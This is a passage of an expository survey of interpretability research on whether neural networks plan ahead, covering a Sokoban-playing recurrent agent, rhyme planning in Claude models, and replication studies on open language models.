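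Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a DRC network sometimes gains extra computing time without being forced to wait. Early in a level, the agent may walk in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Making the agent idle for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of idle steps, the agent then followed the path it had originally taken after the loop for at least 30 moves in at least 60% of levels. They conclude that most loops serve to give the network time to develop its plan. This explanation is teleological, but nothing in these experiments suggests that the network represents the time it will gain.

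### Steering the agent

To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. They tried to steer it onto the long one by adding vectors that the probe had learned for its labels to the agent's activations. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction of movement at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

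Depending on the layer, 90.1% to 98.8% of attempts succeeded when the choice concerned the agent's own path, and 56.2% to 80.6% succeeded when it concerned the path of a box. Random directions of similar size succeeded in about 30% of attempts in most conditions, though the rate varied widely between directions. The plan decoded a few moves into the level had also changed, which suggests that the network was following a different plan rather than just failing to follow the old one.

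Results on standard hard levels were more mixed. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) tried to change the direction of single moves at about 24,000 points. In the most favourable version of the test, they tried every alternative direction and counted a case as a success if any of them worked. The probe for box movements succeeded in 82.5% of cases, and the probe for the agent's movements in only 20.7%. When they stopped steering the agent toward a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

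### How the network builds a route

These experiments show that plans form and change, but not how. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square, and a *channel* is one of these numbers taken across the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and found that 59, which they call *path channels*, hold parts of a plan. One of these, for instance, has high values at the squares where a box will move right. Long-term path channels hold moves that are still far off. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, the later move stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over.

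They tested these labels by erasing what a channel had carried over from the previous step. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still cut the rate by 41.3%, so the difference is not simply due to there being more path channels.

Routes grow through what Taufeeque and colleagues call *plan extension kernels*, small grids of weights that carry activation from a square to its neighbours. Leaving aside turns and some other details, the change in the "right" channel at square $(x,y)$ is roughly

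$$\Delta a(x,y) \approx w_f\,a(x-1,y) + w_b\,a(x+1,y)$$

with both weights positive. The first term extends a route forward from a box, and the second extends one backward from a marked square. Other kernels let a route turn a corner, but their weights are smaller, so a route tends to go straight until something stops it.

The same weights can also undo a route. Walls produce negative activations. If $a(x+1,y)$ is negative, the second term lowers $a(x,y)$, which then lowers the activation at the square before it, and so on back along the route. In one large level, a route growing backward from a marked square came to a fork, went straight on, turned and ran into a wall. Negative activation then spread back to the fork, and the route grew along the other branch. When the researchers made the activations at the wall positive, this backtracking stopped and the network planned a route through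 the wall.

The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at each square, so if two routes for a box both work, a small advantage for one soon eliminates the other. Cutting the connections responsible for this suppression left both routes active.

This account is accurate enough to predict the effect of changing the weights. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, including the outer walls, and long routes tended to fade. Multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4 let it solve a 40×40 level. The researchers found the same kinds of kernel in four other networks they trained separately. But 21 of the 96 channels remain unexplained, and the layout of a DRC network suits a game on a grid unusually well. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of similar plans in a Sokoban network without recurrence, but leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan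 in an arbitrary environment.

The mechanism also evaluates routes. The kernels encode a few of the game's rules, for example that pushing a box to the right moves it one square and that walls block it. A route that breaks these rules loses its activation. Among the remaining routes, the network mostly selects the one that connects first, which is usually the shortest because it takes the fewest ticks to grow. Training penalised every step, but the path channels don't record a route's length or total penalty. Because of this, Taufeeque and colleagues could make the agent take the longer of two paths.

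So the network checks whether a plan can be carried out, but there is much less evidence that it estimates how good each plan would be and compares them. The 2024 study looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search by generating several plans and choosing the most valuable. The 2025 paper argues that the path activations resemble values, since they spread from marked squares and walls and determine which route is chosen. Bush and colleagues' condition requires only that the network evaluate plans by their predicted consequences. Rejecting a route because it would run into a wall seems to satisfy that condition, if modestly.

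### A plan or a habit

The agent's later actions determine the correct label for every square. One could therefore object that the probes detect only what leads to the agent's moves, which might be a habit rather than a plan. Someone who turns left at the post office every evening is in a state that predicts the turn, even when she isn't thinking about her route.

The objection partly applies to the probes. The 2025 paper found that earlier probes had relied partly on channels that only correlate with the plan. Changing the path channels for the agent's own movements redirected the agent in 53.2% of cases, while intervening with the corresponding probe did so in 20.7%.

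On the other hand, the probes don't simply report what is going to happen. They pick up routes that the network drops before the agent has taken them. Bush and colleagues even ran the network on boards with no agent, where there was no later behaviour to predict, and the arrows still linked boxes to marked squares. (On some of these boards the plan later faded away, which they cannot explain.)

Steering is weaker evidence of a plan than its success rates suggest. High activation in a box channel at a given square means that if a box is there, the agent will push it in a particular direction. A habit could take the same form, and overwriting it would change the agent's behaviour just as reliably. Bush and colleagues also repeated the "never" signal at every step, so they may have been blocking a path as much as changing a plan.

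Another of their experiments is harder to explain as habit. They took 200 corridor levels that the network could not solve without extra time, because the agent always pushed the first box onto the marked square at the corridor's mouth. They then added the direction for the *agent* stepping onto that square, as it would have to do later to enter the corridor, but added nothing about the box. With this change, which was most effective in the second layer, the agent could push the box out of the way and solve levels it otherwise failed. One would expect this if the network fits its moves together into a plan, but not if each square simply had its own habitual response, since the agent's later step would then have no bearing on what it does with a box now.

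The network creates new arrows on the map for each board, and before the agent has moved, it can remove an arrow at the start of a route because of a wall at the other end. This mechanism is another reason to say that the network makes plans, even though each arrow may be only a disposition to push a box in one direction from one square.

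## A target chosen in advance: rhyme words in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Sokoban network earned reward for finishing levels, so working out a route early could help it earn more. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token of existing text, which doesn't obviously require having a later word ready. It could write the second line of a couplet based only on grammar and sense, then look for a rhyme at the end. This is *improvisation*, in which the network chooses the target word only when it has to produce it. By then, there may be no word that both rhymes and makes sense.

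The network could instead choose the last word of the line before it writes the first. In *forward planning*, an early internal state causes a specific later output, whether or not it affects the outputs in between. For example, someone can decide to end a speech with a certain joke without changing the rest of the speech. In *backward planning*, the early state also shapes the outputs in between so that they lead up to the target. Neither definition requires the network to evaluate anything, so both are weaker than the standard Bush and colleagues applied to Sokoban.

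Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes. On this account, features for sound and features for meaning would jointly raise the probability of one word at the end of the line.

### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The researchers asked the model for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They then traced the word "rabbit" back through the features of a cross-layer transcoder, the substitute for the model's MLPs described earlier.

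Much of the activity that led to "rabbit" was already present at the line break, which is a separate token. Features active on the word "it" fed into features for rhyming with that sound, which activated features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, these candidate features fed into others that directly raised the probability of the token "rabbit". The full diagram also contained features for words with an "ab" sound, which matches "grab", so the network represented more of the rhyme than its last syllable.

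The presence of "habit" suggests that the features active at the line break reflect rhyme as well as topic, because the word's only evident connection to the first line is its sound. A rabbit feature alone might reflect only the topic, since a line about a carrot makes rabbits likely whatever the rhyme.

### Changing the target

Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by intervening in the original model. In one set of tests, they changed the features at the line break and measured the probability of the last word, without having the model rewrite the line. Suppressing or injecting planned words strongly affected that probability. Since the words in between stayed the same, the effect must have come through attention to the line break.

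The researchers also steered against "rabbit" and "habit" and toward "green" at different tokens, one at a time, using a feature they had found in a different poem. This changed the last word only at the line break. That makes the line break the *planning site*, the place where changing the internal state changes the later target. The result also shows that steering toward "green" doesn't produce "green" wherever it is applied.

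Next, Lindsey and colleagues let the model write the whole second line again. It ended the line with "habit" when they suppressed "rabbit", and with "green" when they injected "green". So the state at the line break appears to determine the ending. However, they usually suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value, which pushes the model away from "rabbit" as well as removing the plan.

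The researchers looked for backward planning by tracing what led the model to write "like" in "like a starving rabbit". The same rabbit features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, which tend to be active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model switched to a transition that suited "habit". The target therefore influenced a word three words before it. The explanation "it wrote 'like a' in order to end on 'rabbit'" rests largely on this experiment, which concerns one phrase in one poem.

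Lindsey and colleagues ran a broader test on a random sample of 25 poems. They injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning site, and in 70% of cases the model ended its line with the injected word. The table shows four of the poems they published as successes.

| Rhyme in the original couplet | Line after injecting "rabbit" | Line after injecting "green" |
|---|---|---|
| light / night | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
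| fall / all | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| delight / might | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. |
| Claude / flawed | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

Most of these lines lead up to their new endings. For example, the moonlight now falls on a path so that a rabbit can be on it. This is better evidence of backward planning than the word "like", because whole lines changed along with the target. But none of the new endings rhymes, although the planned word was supposed to provide the rhyme, and "helpful and green" makes little sense either. The Sokoban network dropped a route when it ran into a wall, but nothing comparable happened here. The intervention may have bypassed any check the model has, since it inserts the word after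 the point where the sound features would normally have selected it. These experiments show the network following a target, but they give no evidence that it judges whether the target is a good one.

### A word or an animal

Lindsey and colleagues count one of the "rabbit" lines as a success even though it ends in "hare". The line missed its target if the injected state stood for the word "rabbit", but not if it stood for the animal. This suggests that the state represents something closer to a concept than a word. The "green" feature suggests the same, since it is active on the word in many contexts, even when it is misspelled.

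A concept alone can't explain the original couplet, however. "Hare" and "bunny" would suit a hungry carrot-eater about as well as "rabbit", but they don't rhyme with "grab it", so something at the line break must also track the word's sound. Perhaps the sound features do this, while the candidate feature stands for the animal. In the poem about raindrops, the first line ends in "fall", so no "it" sound would have favoured "rabbit" over "hare". This is a guess, and one line can't test it. But it affects what the model's target is, because a plan to end on a certain kind of animal, unlike a plan to end on a particular word, leaves the choice of word until later and so leaves some room for improvisation.

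### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have no feature for the planned word, or that the model may not always plan. In the first case, planning could still be the model's normal way of writing verse. In the second, the model improvises much of the time, and the rabbit couplet shows only one of its methods.

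The diagrams also leave out much of what one would want to understand about how a plan is carried out. The method takes the attention weights as given, so, as Ameisen and colleagues explain, it accounts for the information that passes between positions but not for why the model moved it. The rabbit diagram therefore shows that the end of the line draws on the line break, but not how the network detects that the line is about to end and that the stored word is now due.

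Even the interventions don't test every arrow in a diagram. The method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer agree with the diagram automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mainly on changes in what the model writes, which don't have this problem.

The paper gives a success rate for the 25-poem test but no steering strength. In a different experiment in the same paper, making the model produce synonyms instead of antonyms required about four times the features' usual activation, and the published version used six times. Steering that strong may not reflect what the features do at ordinary levels. The tracing of the unaltered couplet helps here, because it found the rabbit features active without any steering.

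Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, describe the Haiku work as qualitative, which is fair for a detailed study of one couplet and a short test on 25 more. The model is also closed, so outsiders can't repeat the interventions on it. Maar and colleagues could steer rhymes in many open models, but Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, found only one that causally relied on the rhyme information at the line break.

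### Planned words in newer models

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to decompose whole mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now focuses more on work with nearer-term safety uses, including monitoring what models compute but don't write down. Its newer tools therefore reveal less about the steps between "grab it" and "rabbit", but they make it easier to read a planned word in a larger model.

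One of these tools translates activations into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. They train one copy, the verbaliser, to turn an activation $h$ into a short description $z$. They train the other, the reconstructor $R$, to recover the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

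$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The idea is that a description which leaves out what the activation contains will lead to a poor reconstruction.

They applied this to Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than 3.5 Haiku, using the same couplet. At the line break, the descriptions suggested that the verse would end in "rabbit", and one of the endings they listed also used "habit". The transcoder had found the same two candidates in the older model.

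The descriptions are unreliable in detail, though. They mentioned a white jacket that appears nowhere in the poem. One described "rabbit" as just written when it was still to come, which makes it harder to use the descriptions as evidence that the model represents future words.

The descriptions' forward-looking style also comes partly from training. Before the main training, the researchers taught the verbaliser to imitate summaries by another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" when predicting the next text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much this kind of initial training matters, using a small open model. A verbaliser first trained on implausible statements supported reconstructions nearly as accurate as the others did, but 99.3% of its statements were still implausible after the main training. So a good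 reconstruction doesn't show that the description is true, and a description of a plan is at most a reason to test whether the plan exists.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test it. They edited the description at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference $\Delta$ between the results. Then they steered the model at the line break alone:

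$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the push relative to the size of the original activation. When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or higher, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, with about equal frequency. One line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". As in Haiku, the model followed the new target even though it didn't rhyme.

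The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were incoherent, including one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers acknowledge that, because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the steering might have made that word more likely in general without replacing a plan.

In a stricter intervention, the researchers replaced the activation at the line break with one reconstructed from the edited description, instead of adding a direction. This consistently produced "mouse" in 3.5 Haiku, at the layer where the earlier work had located the planning, but had no effect on Opus 4.6. The Haiku finding therefore doesn't depend on the transcoder, which was its weakest point. In Opus 4.6, the plan may sit at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. There is reasonably good evidence that Opus 4.6 plans the rhyme,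 but weaker evidence that it keeps the plan in one place.

A second tool, the Jacobian lens, looks for activity that makes the model more likely to produce a given word now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it, for each layer $\ell$, by the average

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

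The derivative measures how a small change to the activation at position $t$ would alter the final activation at that position or a later one. Averaging over a thousand texts leaves the effects that hold across many contexts. Applying $J_\ell$ to an activation, then the model's usual output step, ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that noisy positions corrupt this average and developed a version that mostly discards them.

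Unlike a probe, the lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model goes on to write. But it doesn't distinguish a word coming at the end of the line from one coming next, so a high rank for "rabbit" shows that the model is disposed to write the word at some point, but not when.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when Claude writes a couplet, the lens detects the planned rhyme word at the start of the line. Swapping it for another word changes the whole line, which is again what we would expect from backward planning. Other swaps bear on the puzzle about the hare. Each pattern the lens detects is tied to a single word, yet replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to match. A pattern identified by a word can evidently function as a concept, so the state at the line break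 may represent both a word and a concept.

The researchers also removed the most active of these patterns throughout the text. The model still wrote fluently, but its rhyming poetry became worse than that of a much smaller intact model. This fits the view that good rhyming depends on planned words. However, the removal also took away whatever else the patterns represented, and the model also became worse at summarising.

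## Anticipating the next rhyme or remembering the last one

Once a first line has ended in "grab it", few words can end the second. A state at the line break that only recorded the sound of "grab it" would therefore predict the coming rhyme well, although it would stand for something the network had already read. Suppose that $r_1$ is the last word of the first line, $r_2$ is the last word of the second, and $c(r)$ is the rhyme sound of the word $r$. In every couplet that rhymes,

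$$c(r_1) = c(r_2)$$

If the two lines always rhyme, a probe that recovers the first line's end sound recovers the second's with exactly the same accuracy, so its success can't show which one the state represents. The network may have no target at the line break and just remember the last rhyme until it needs a matching word, which would be improvisation.

### Predicting later words from one state

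The same ambiguity affects earlier work on decoding later words. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much a single activation reveals about the tokens after the next one. They took the activation at the last token of a text in GPT-J-6B, an open model, and inserted it into a run on an unrelated prompt, which they had trained to bring out whatever the activation held about later tokens. At the best layer, the second run predicted the token after next correctly in over 48% of cases, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of adjacent tokens.

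One of their examples shows why this doesn't establish anticipation. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The activation at "in" may already represent "York", or it may represent only Madison Square Garden, from which the model could compute the city during the second run.

Pal and colleagues didn't call their finding planning, but Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used the word for similar results in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained probes on the model's internal state at the end of a prompt to predict properties of the whole response, such as its length, the animal that would appear in a story, or the answer the model would choose after explaining its reasons. The probes did better than chance on all of these, though by less on datasets they hadn't been trained on. The researchers concluded that models plan part of their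 response as soon as they have read the prompt, but left open whether the probed states influence what the model writes.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object that a model printing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is predictable many tokens ahead without a plan, because it only has to add two each time. They also ran a causal test on the story animals task, in which a model reads the first sentence of a story and adds a sentence that introduces a new animal. They paired prompts that led to different animals, then replaced the state at the end of one prompt, at every layer, with the state from the other. The model switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases and usually kept its original one. Llama-3-8B, the only model in this test that Dong and colleagues had also studied, responded more often than the others, but still rarely.

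The patch left the story's first sentence unchanged, so the model could still use it when it had to name an animal. The result is therefore consistent with the model choosing the animal late. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that it doesn't rule out a plan spread over several positions.

### What a memory of the last rhyme can't explain

Both "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme with "grab it", so a memory of the sound alone doesn't favour either word. If the network's state at the line break represents one of them, and the next line then ends on that word, the state holds more than the last rhyme. Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate features for "rabbit" and "habit", which is evidence of this kind. The carrot that favours "rabbit" is also in the past, since it appears in the first line, but a network that has combined the topic and the sound into a candidate word before the next line begins has already anticipated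 something.

It also matters where the network reads the rhyme from. Attention gives every later position direct access to the first rhyme word, so an improvising network can attend back to that word near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen found this pattern in the larger Qwen3 models they studied. In such a network, the state at the line break might predict the rhyme perfectly and still have no effect on it. Intervening on that state would show whether it affects the rhyme. An effect wouldn't rule out memory, however, because the network could have copied the first word's sound to the line break and read it from there.

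The effect of the change also has to last until the rhyme at the end of the next line. The state at the line break helps determine the first word of that line, whether or not the network has planned the last word. An intervention there could therefore change the first word without changing the rhyme.

Steering at the first rhyme word can't distinguish memory from anticipation if researchers look only at the final rhyme. If they push the network's state at the rhyme word "it" toward a different sound, a network that plans would choose a new target to match, while one that only remembers would find the new sound when it attended back. Both would end the second line on the new rhyme, because the intervention has in effect changed how the first line ended. Maar and colleagues could steer every model they tested at the first rhyme word, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only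 in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Failing the test at the line break is also inconclusive, because a model may still be planning at the word before, which is the first rhyme word. It has read the whole first line by then, so it could choose its next rhyme there and never store it at the line break.

### One model out of fourteen

Ma and Rui used probes and patches at the same positions in fourteen open models. The models, from Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families, range from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Before turning to rhyme, the researchers checked whether activations generally reveal distant tokens. On ordinary text, their probes became steadily less accurate the further ahead they predicted. At eight tokens ahead, they did no better than a baseline that used only how common each token was.

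For the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, and the models under study completed the second lines. The probes had to predict the last word of each completed couplet, which came an average of eight tokens after the line break. Probes at the line break did far better than the eight-token probes had done on ordinary text. In the largest model of each family, they also did better than probes on the words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme.

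This advantage grew with model size. Ma and Rui compared accuracy at the line break with accuracy at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the largest gap at any layer rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In the other two families, they could not distinguish the gap from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it was clearly positive in the largest models.

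The control on ordinary text rules out that any activation would reveal a token eight places ahead, but the probe could still be relying on the network's memory of the first rhyme word, since ordinary text rarely contains an earlier word that fixes the sound of a later one. Another of their results makes memory quite plausible. Probes on the first rhyme word predicted the second well even in the earliest layers, where the activations reflect little more than which word is there. So a probe can predict the end of the second line from the end of the first even if the network has anticipated nothing. Ma and Rui mention a related possibility, that the line break attends to the rhyme word and passively collects information that later computation doesn't use.

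They used patching to test whether anything reads it. The two prompts in each of their five pairs differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". Both prompts also included the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". The researchers patched activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, one position and layer at a time, and counted how many of the resulting lines rhymed with "fear".

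In Gemma-3-27B, patching the first rhyme word worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it redirected 63% of the lines. Ma and Rui call this change a handoff. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the five pairs responded very differently. In every other model, patching the line break had little or no effect at any layer. Steering gave the same contrast between the largest models of the three families.

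The table shows the share of lines redirected when Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one position in all layers at once.

| Model | Patching the first rhyme word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Both figures for Gemma-3-27B can be high because information passes from the first rhyme word to the line break, so changing that word also affects the line break. In the other three models, the rhyme must reach the end of the line by a path that bypasses the line break. Yet probes could also find the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. The counting experiments described earlier also found information that was present but that the network did not use.

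Ma and Rui also traced how information about the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching one attention head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the first rhyme word. Patching the top five together, all in layers 28 and 30, redirected 46% of lines. In a stricter test, they changed only what these heads took from the first rhyme word. This redirected 57% of lines, about 90% of the best result from replacing the whole state at a single layer. Patching the MLPs at the line break had no effect.

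The behavior of these heads looks a lot like copying, since three of them direct at least 95% of their attention from the line break to the first rhyme word. A redirected line also counted as a success if it ended on any word that rhymed with the inserted one. The results would be the same if the line break held only the sound of "fear" and the network chose a word several tokens later. Gemma-3-27B uses the information at the line break, and the effect persists through the words in between, but this doesn't show that the network has already selected a particular word. A better test would take two first lines that share a rhyme but make different endings likely for the second line, such as "night" and "light", and patch the line break from one to the other. If the last word changed accordingly, the line break would have to hold more than a sound.

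When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the first rhyme word or the line break in the same model, it still rhymed well. It rhymed poorly only when they blocked both, so the line break doesn't seem to be the network's only source for the rhyme. Ma and Rui warn that the state at the line break might influence the rhyme only when an experimenter swaps in a different state.

### Small models

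An attempt to reproduce the Haiku result in small open models at first seemed to succeed. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026), Jacopin reported an experiment modelled on the test with "rabbit" and "green". He suppressed features for a poem's natural rhyme and injected a feature for a different one, at each token in turn. In Gemma 2 2B, as in Haiku, the intervention worked at only one position. Injecting "around" there raised the probability of that word from almost zero to about 46%.

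But Jacopin's prompts stopped just before the rhyme word, and the intervention worked at the final token of the prompt. A network that improvised its rhymes would respond the same way, since pushing it toward "around" as it chooses a word makes "around" more likely. In July, Jacopin added a note correcting the original claim and reporting that in these small models, the same intervention at the line break, the planning site in Haiku, has no effect on the rhyme. The April paper is therefore not independent evidence that a model plans its rhymes at the line break.

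The paper's title could also mislead readers, because "prolepsis" is Jacopin's term for commitment early in the network's layers, not early in the poem. He argues that a transformer settles on an answer in its early layers and that no later layer corrects it. A network could do this separately for each word as it produces that word, so the claim is compatible with pure improvisation.

In September, Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested the line break more thoroughly, using four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and six openly available transcoders, in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. In all seven, steering worked only at the final token of the prompt or the one before it, and the effect was large enough to change what the model would write in only two. Steering with random directions also had its greatest effect near the end of the prompt, but that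 effect was far smaller. Jacopin also examined every active feature at the line breaks and found that features promoting the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line.

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model little to plan, so Jacopin cut the poems off at the line break before the fourth line and had the models write the whole line. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing the natural rhyme and injecting "around" at this line break made "around" the *first* word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, which never happened without steering. One such line, "Around the town, she went about," still ends on the rhyme the poem called for. In Haiku, by contrast, a line steered toward "green" ended on "green".

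With steering, the number of lines ending in the injected word's rhyme group rose from 21 to 38. But 34 of those 38 lines contained "around" before their last word, usually because steering had put it at the start. Excluding such lines leaves 4 with steering and 20 without it. So there is no sign that steering gave the network a new target for the end of the line.

This difference from Haiku may be partly due to how the researchers found their features. Lindsey and colleagues traced features back from a completed line. Jacopin could not do this, so he chose features by the words they directly promote. A feature chosen because it directly promotes "around" is likely to produce that word immediately, and his search could have missed a plan carried by other features.

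He therefore ran another test that needed no features. He took pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme. He then replaced the model's entire state at the following line break, in every layer, with the state from the other poem. The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the replacement. This difference could easily be chance, and the test was large enough to detect an effect if the replacement redirected the rhyme about 1.4% of the time.

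The two states had a cosine similarity of 0.925, where 1 would mean that they pointed in exactly the same direction. Since the poems differed in only one word, the line break must carry some trace of that word, but the network apparently doesn't use this trace to choose the next rhyme. The original word remained in the poem, where the network could still attend to it.

This experiment used only Gemma 2 2B, partly because Llama 3.2 1B rarely rhymed on such poems. Even Gemma followed the expected rhyme in only about 28% of unpatched lines, so if the line break fully controlled the rhyme, the patch should have redirected roughly 28% of lines. It redirected fewer than 1%, which is still strong evidence that the line break does not control the rhyme in this model.

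Jacopin describes his findings as a boundary condition on the work on Haiku rather than a refutation of it. The models may be too small to plan their rhymes, or they may plan in a form that his transcoders can't detect. The patching result is evidence against the second explanation, at least for a plan held at the line break. He thinks improvisation is the simplest account, but acknowledges that he infers this from a null result. His caution seems right, because a network could also form a target at the first rhyme word, which his patch left untouched.

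Model size alone doesn't explain which models use the rhyme information at the line break. Gemma-3-27B does, but the larger Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B apparently don't. Ma and Rui leave open what in Gemma's design or training makes the difference.

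## Fitting the earlier words to the later one

If a network's target doesn't change the words before it, the network didn't write those words in order to reach the target. Suppose a driver decides at breakfast to buy milk on the way home, then takes her usual road, which passes the shop. Her decision explains why she comes home with milk, but not why she took that road. Forward planning alone is like this. Backward planning is like taking a longer road because the shop is on it, in which case we can say that she went that way to buy milk.

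The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku's target word changes the words before it came from one instance of the phrase "like a" and a small set of rewritten lines. In larger studies of open models, Hanna and Ameisen found little of this backward planning in verse, while Maar and colleagues found it in every model they tried.

Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if it internally represents a word or concept at least two tokens ahead, and that same representation produces both forward and backward planning. For example, after reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is" whatever the capital is, so the representation of "Austin" doesn't influence it. This would be forward planning without backward planning.

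### "An" before "accountant"

The smallest case of backward planning involves a single earlier word. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" continues naturally with "an accountant", and the choice of "an" over "a" depends on a noun the model hasn't written yet. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Only 105 called for "an", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. The researchers therefore scored the two articles separately. Every model wrote "a" in over 80% of the cases that called for it. The two smallest models never wrote "an". The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes wrote it when it was called for, and the 14-billion-parameter model did so over 80% of the time.

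The small models failed even when they could work out the later word. In a parallel task, a model reads that there were 5 dogs but 4 left, and has to continue "Now there" with "is 1". Small models almost always got the number right but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so the number didn't affect the verb before it.

To find out what the more successful models were doing, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to look for features of the coming noun at the word "is". They counted a feature as a planning feature if it promoted the noun or if the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. They set these features to zero when a model had predicted the right article, and multiplied them by five when it had predicted the wrong one. Zeroing the features made the right article less likely. Boosting them made it more likely, while boosting random features didn't help. Both effects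 appeared almost only where the right article was "an", which makes sense if "a" is the default and a model can produce it without representing the noun.

The planned noun seems to influence its article largely through intermediate features, including ones that promote "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a feature for "accountant" might instead raise the score of "an" directly, because its direction in activation space happens to overlap with the direction that raises that score. They changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed, which left only their direct effect on the output. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning features now did harm about as often as good.

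One could also object that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. Writing "an" would then be the start of that unit, just as writing the first letter of "accountant" is the start of the word, and not a means of reaching it. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan in "there is 1 dog left", where a stored unit is much less plausible. This is a good reply, since the model has to do a subtraction to know which verb it needs. But the model might determine that the answer is singular without representing the number 1.

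Maar and colleagues tested this possibility in Gemma 3 27B, using questions about how many things were left. They steered the model at the question mark to try to change its answer from 3 to 1. Across ten test questions, this produced "is" in 9.4% of answers and "1" in 9.0%. On one question the rates were 93% and 58%. When they wrote "is" into the prompt instead, the model never answered "1". The steering must therefore have changed the number in some way other than through the verb, which suggests that it reached a representation of the answer. But the steering seldom worked, and it never changed an answer of 1 into 3.

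The choice of article also helps to produce the noun. Given the right article, Qwen-3 models above 4 billion parameters wrote the intended noun over 80% of the time, but given the wrong one, even the best models did so only 30% to 40% of the time. "An" therefore makes "accountant" more likely, as we would expect if the article is a means of producing the noun. The models can also fit the later word to the earlier one. When the researchers supplied "is" where the sum called for "are", the two largest models tended to write "1", which matched the verb but was the wrong answer.

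Results in other languages were mixed. In Spanish, where the choice of "el" or "la" depends on the noun that follows, the models had few planning features and changing them had little effect. Chinese nouns require particular measure words, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In a test with only ten sentences, replacing the features for one noun with those for another produced the new noun's measure word in up to 52% of cases.

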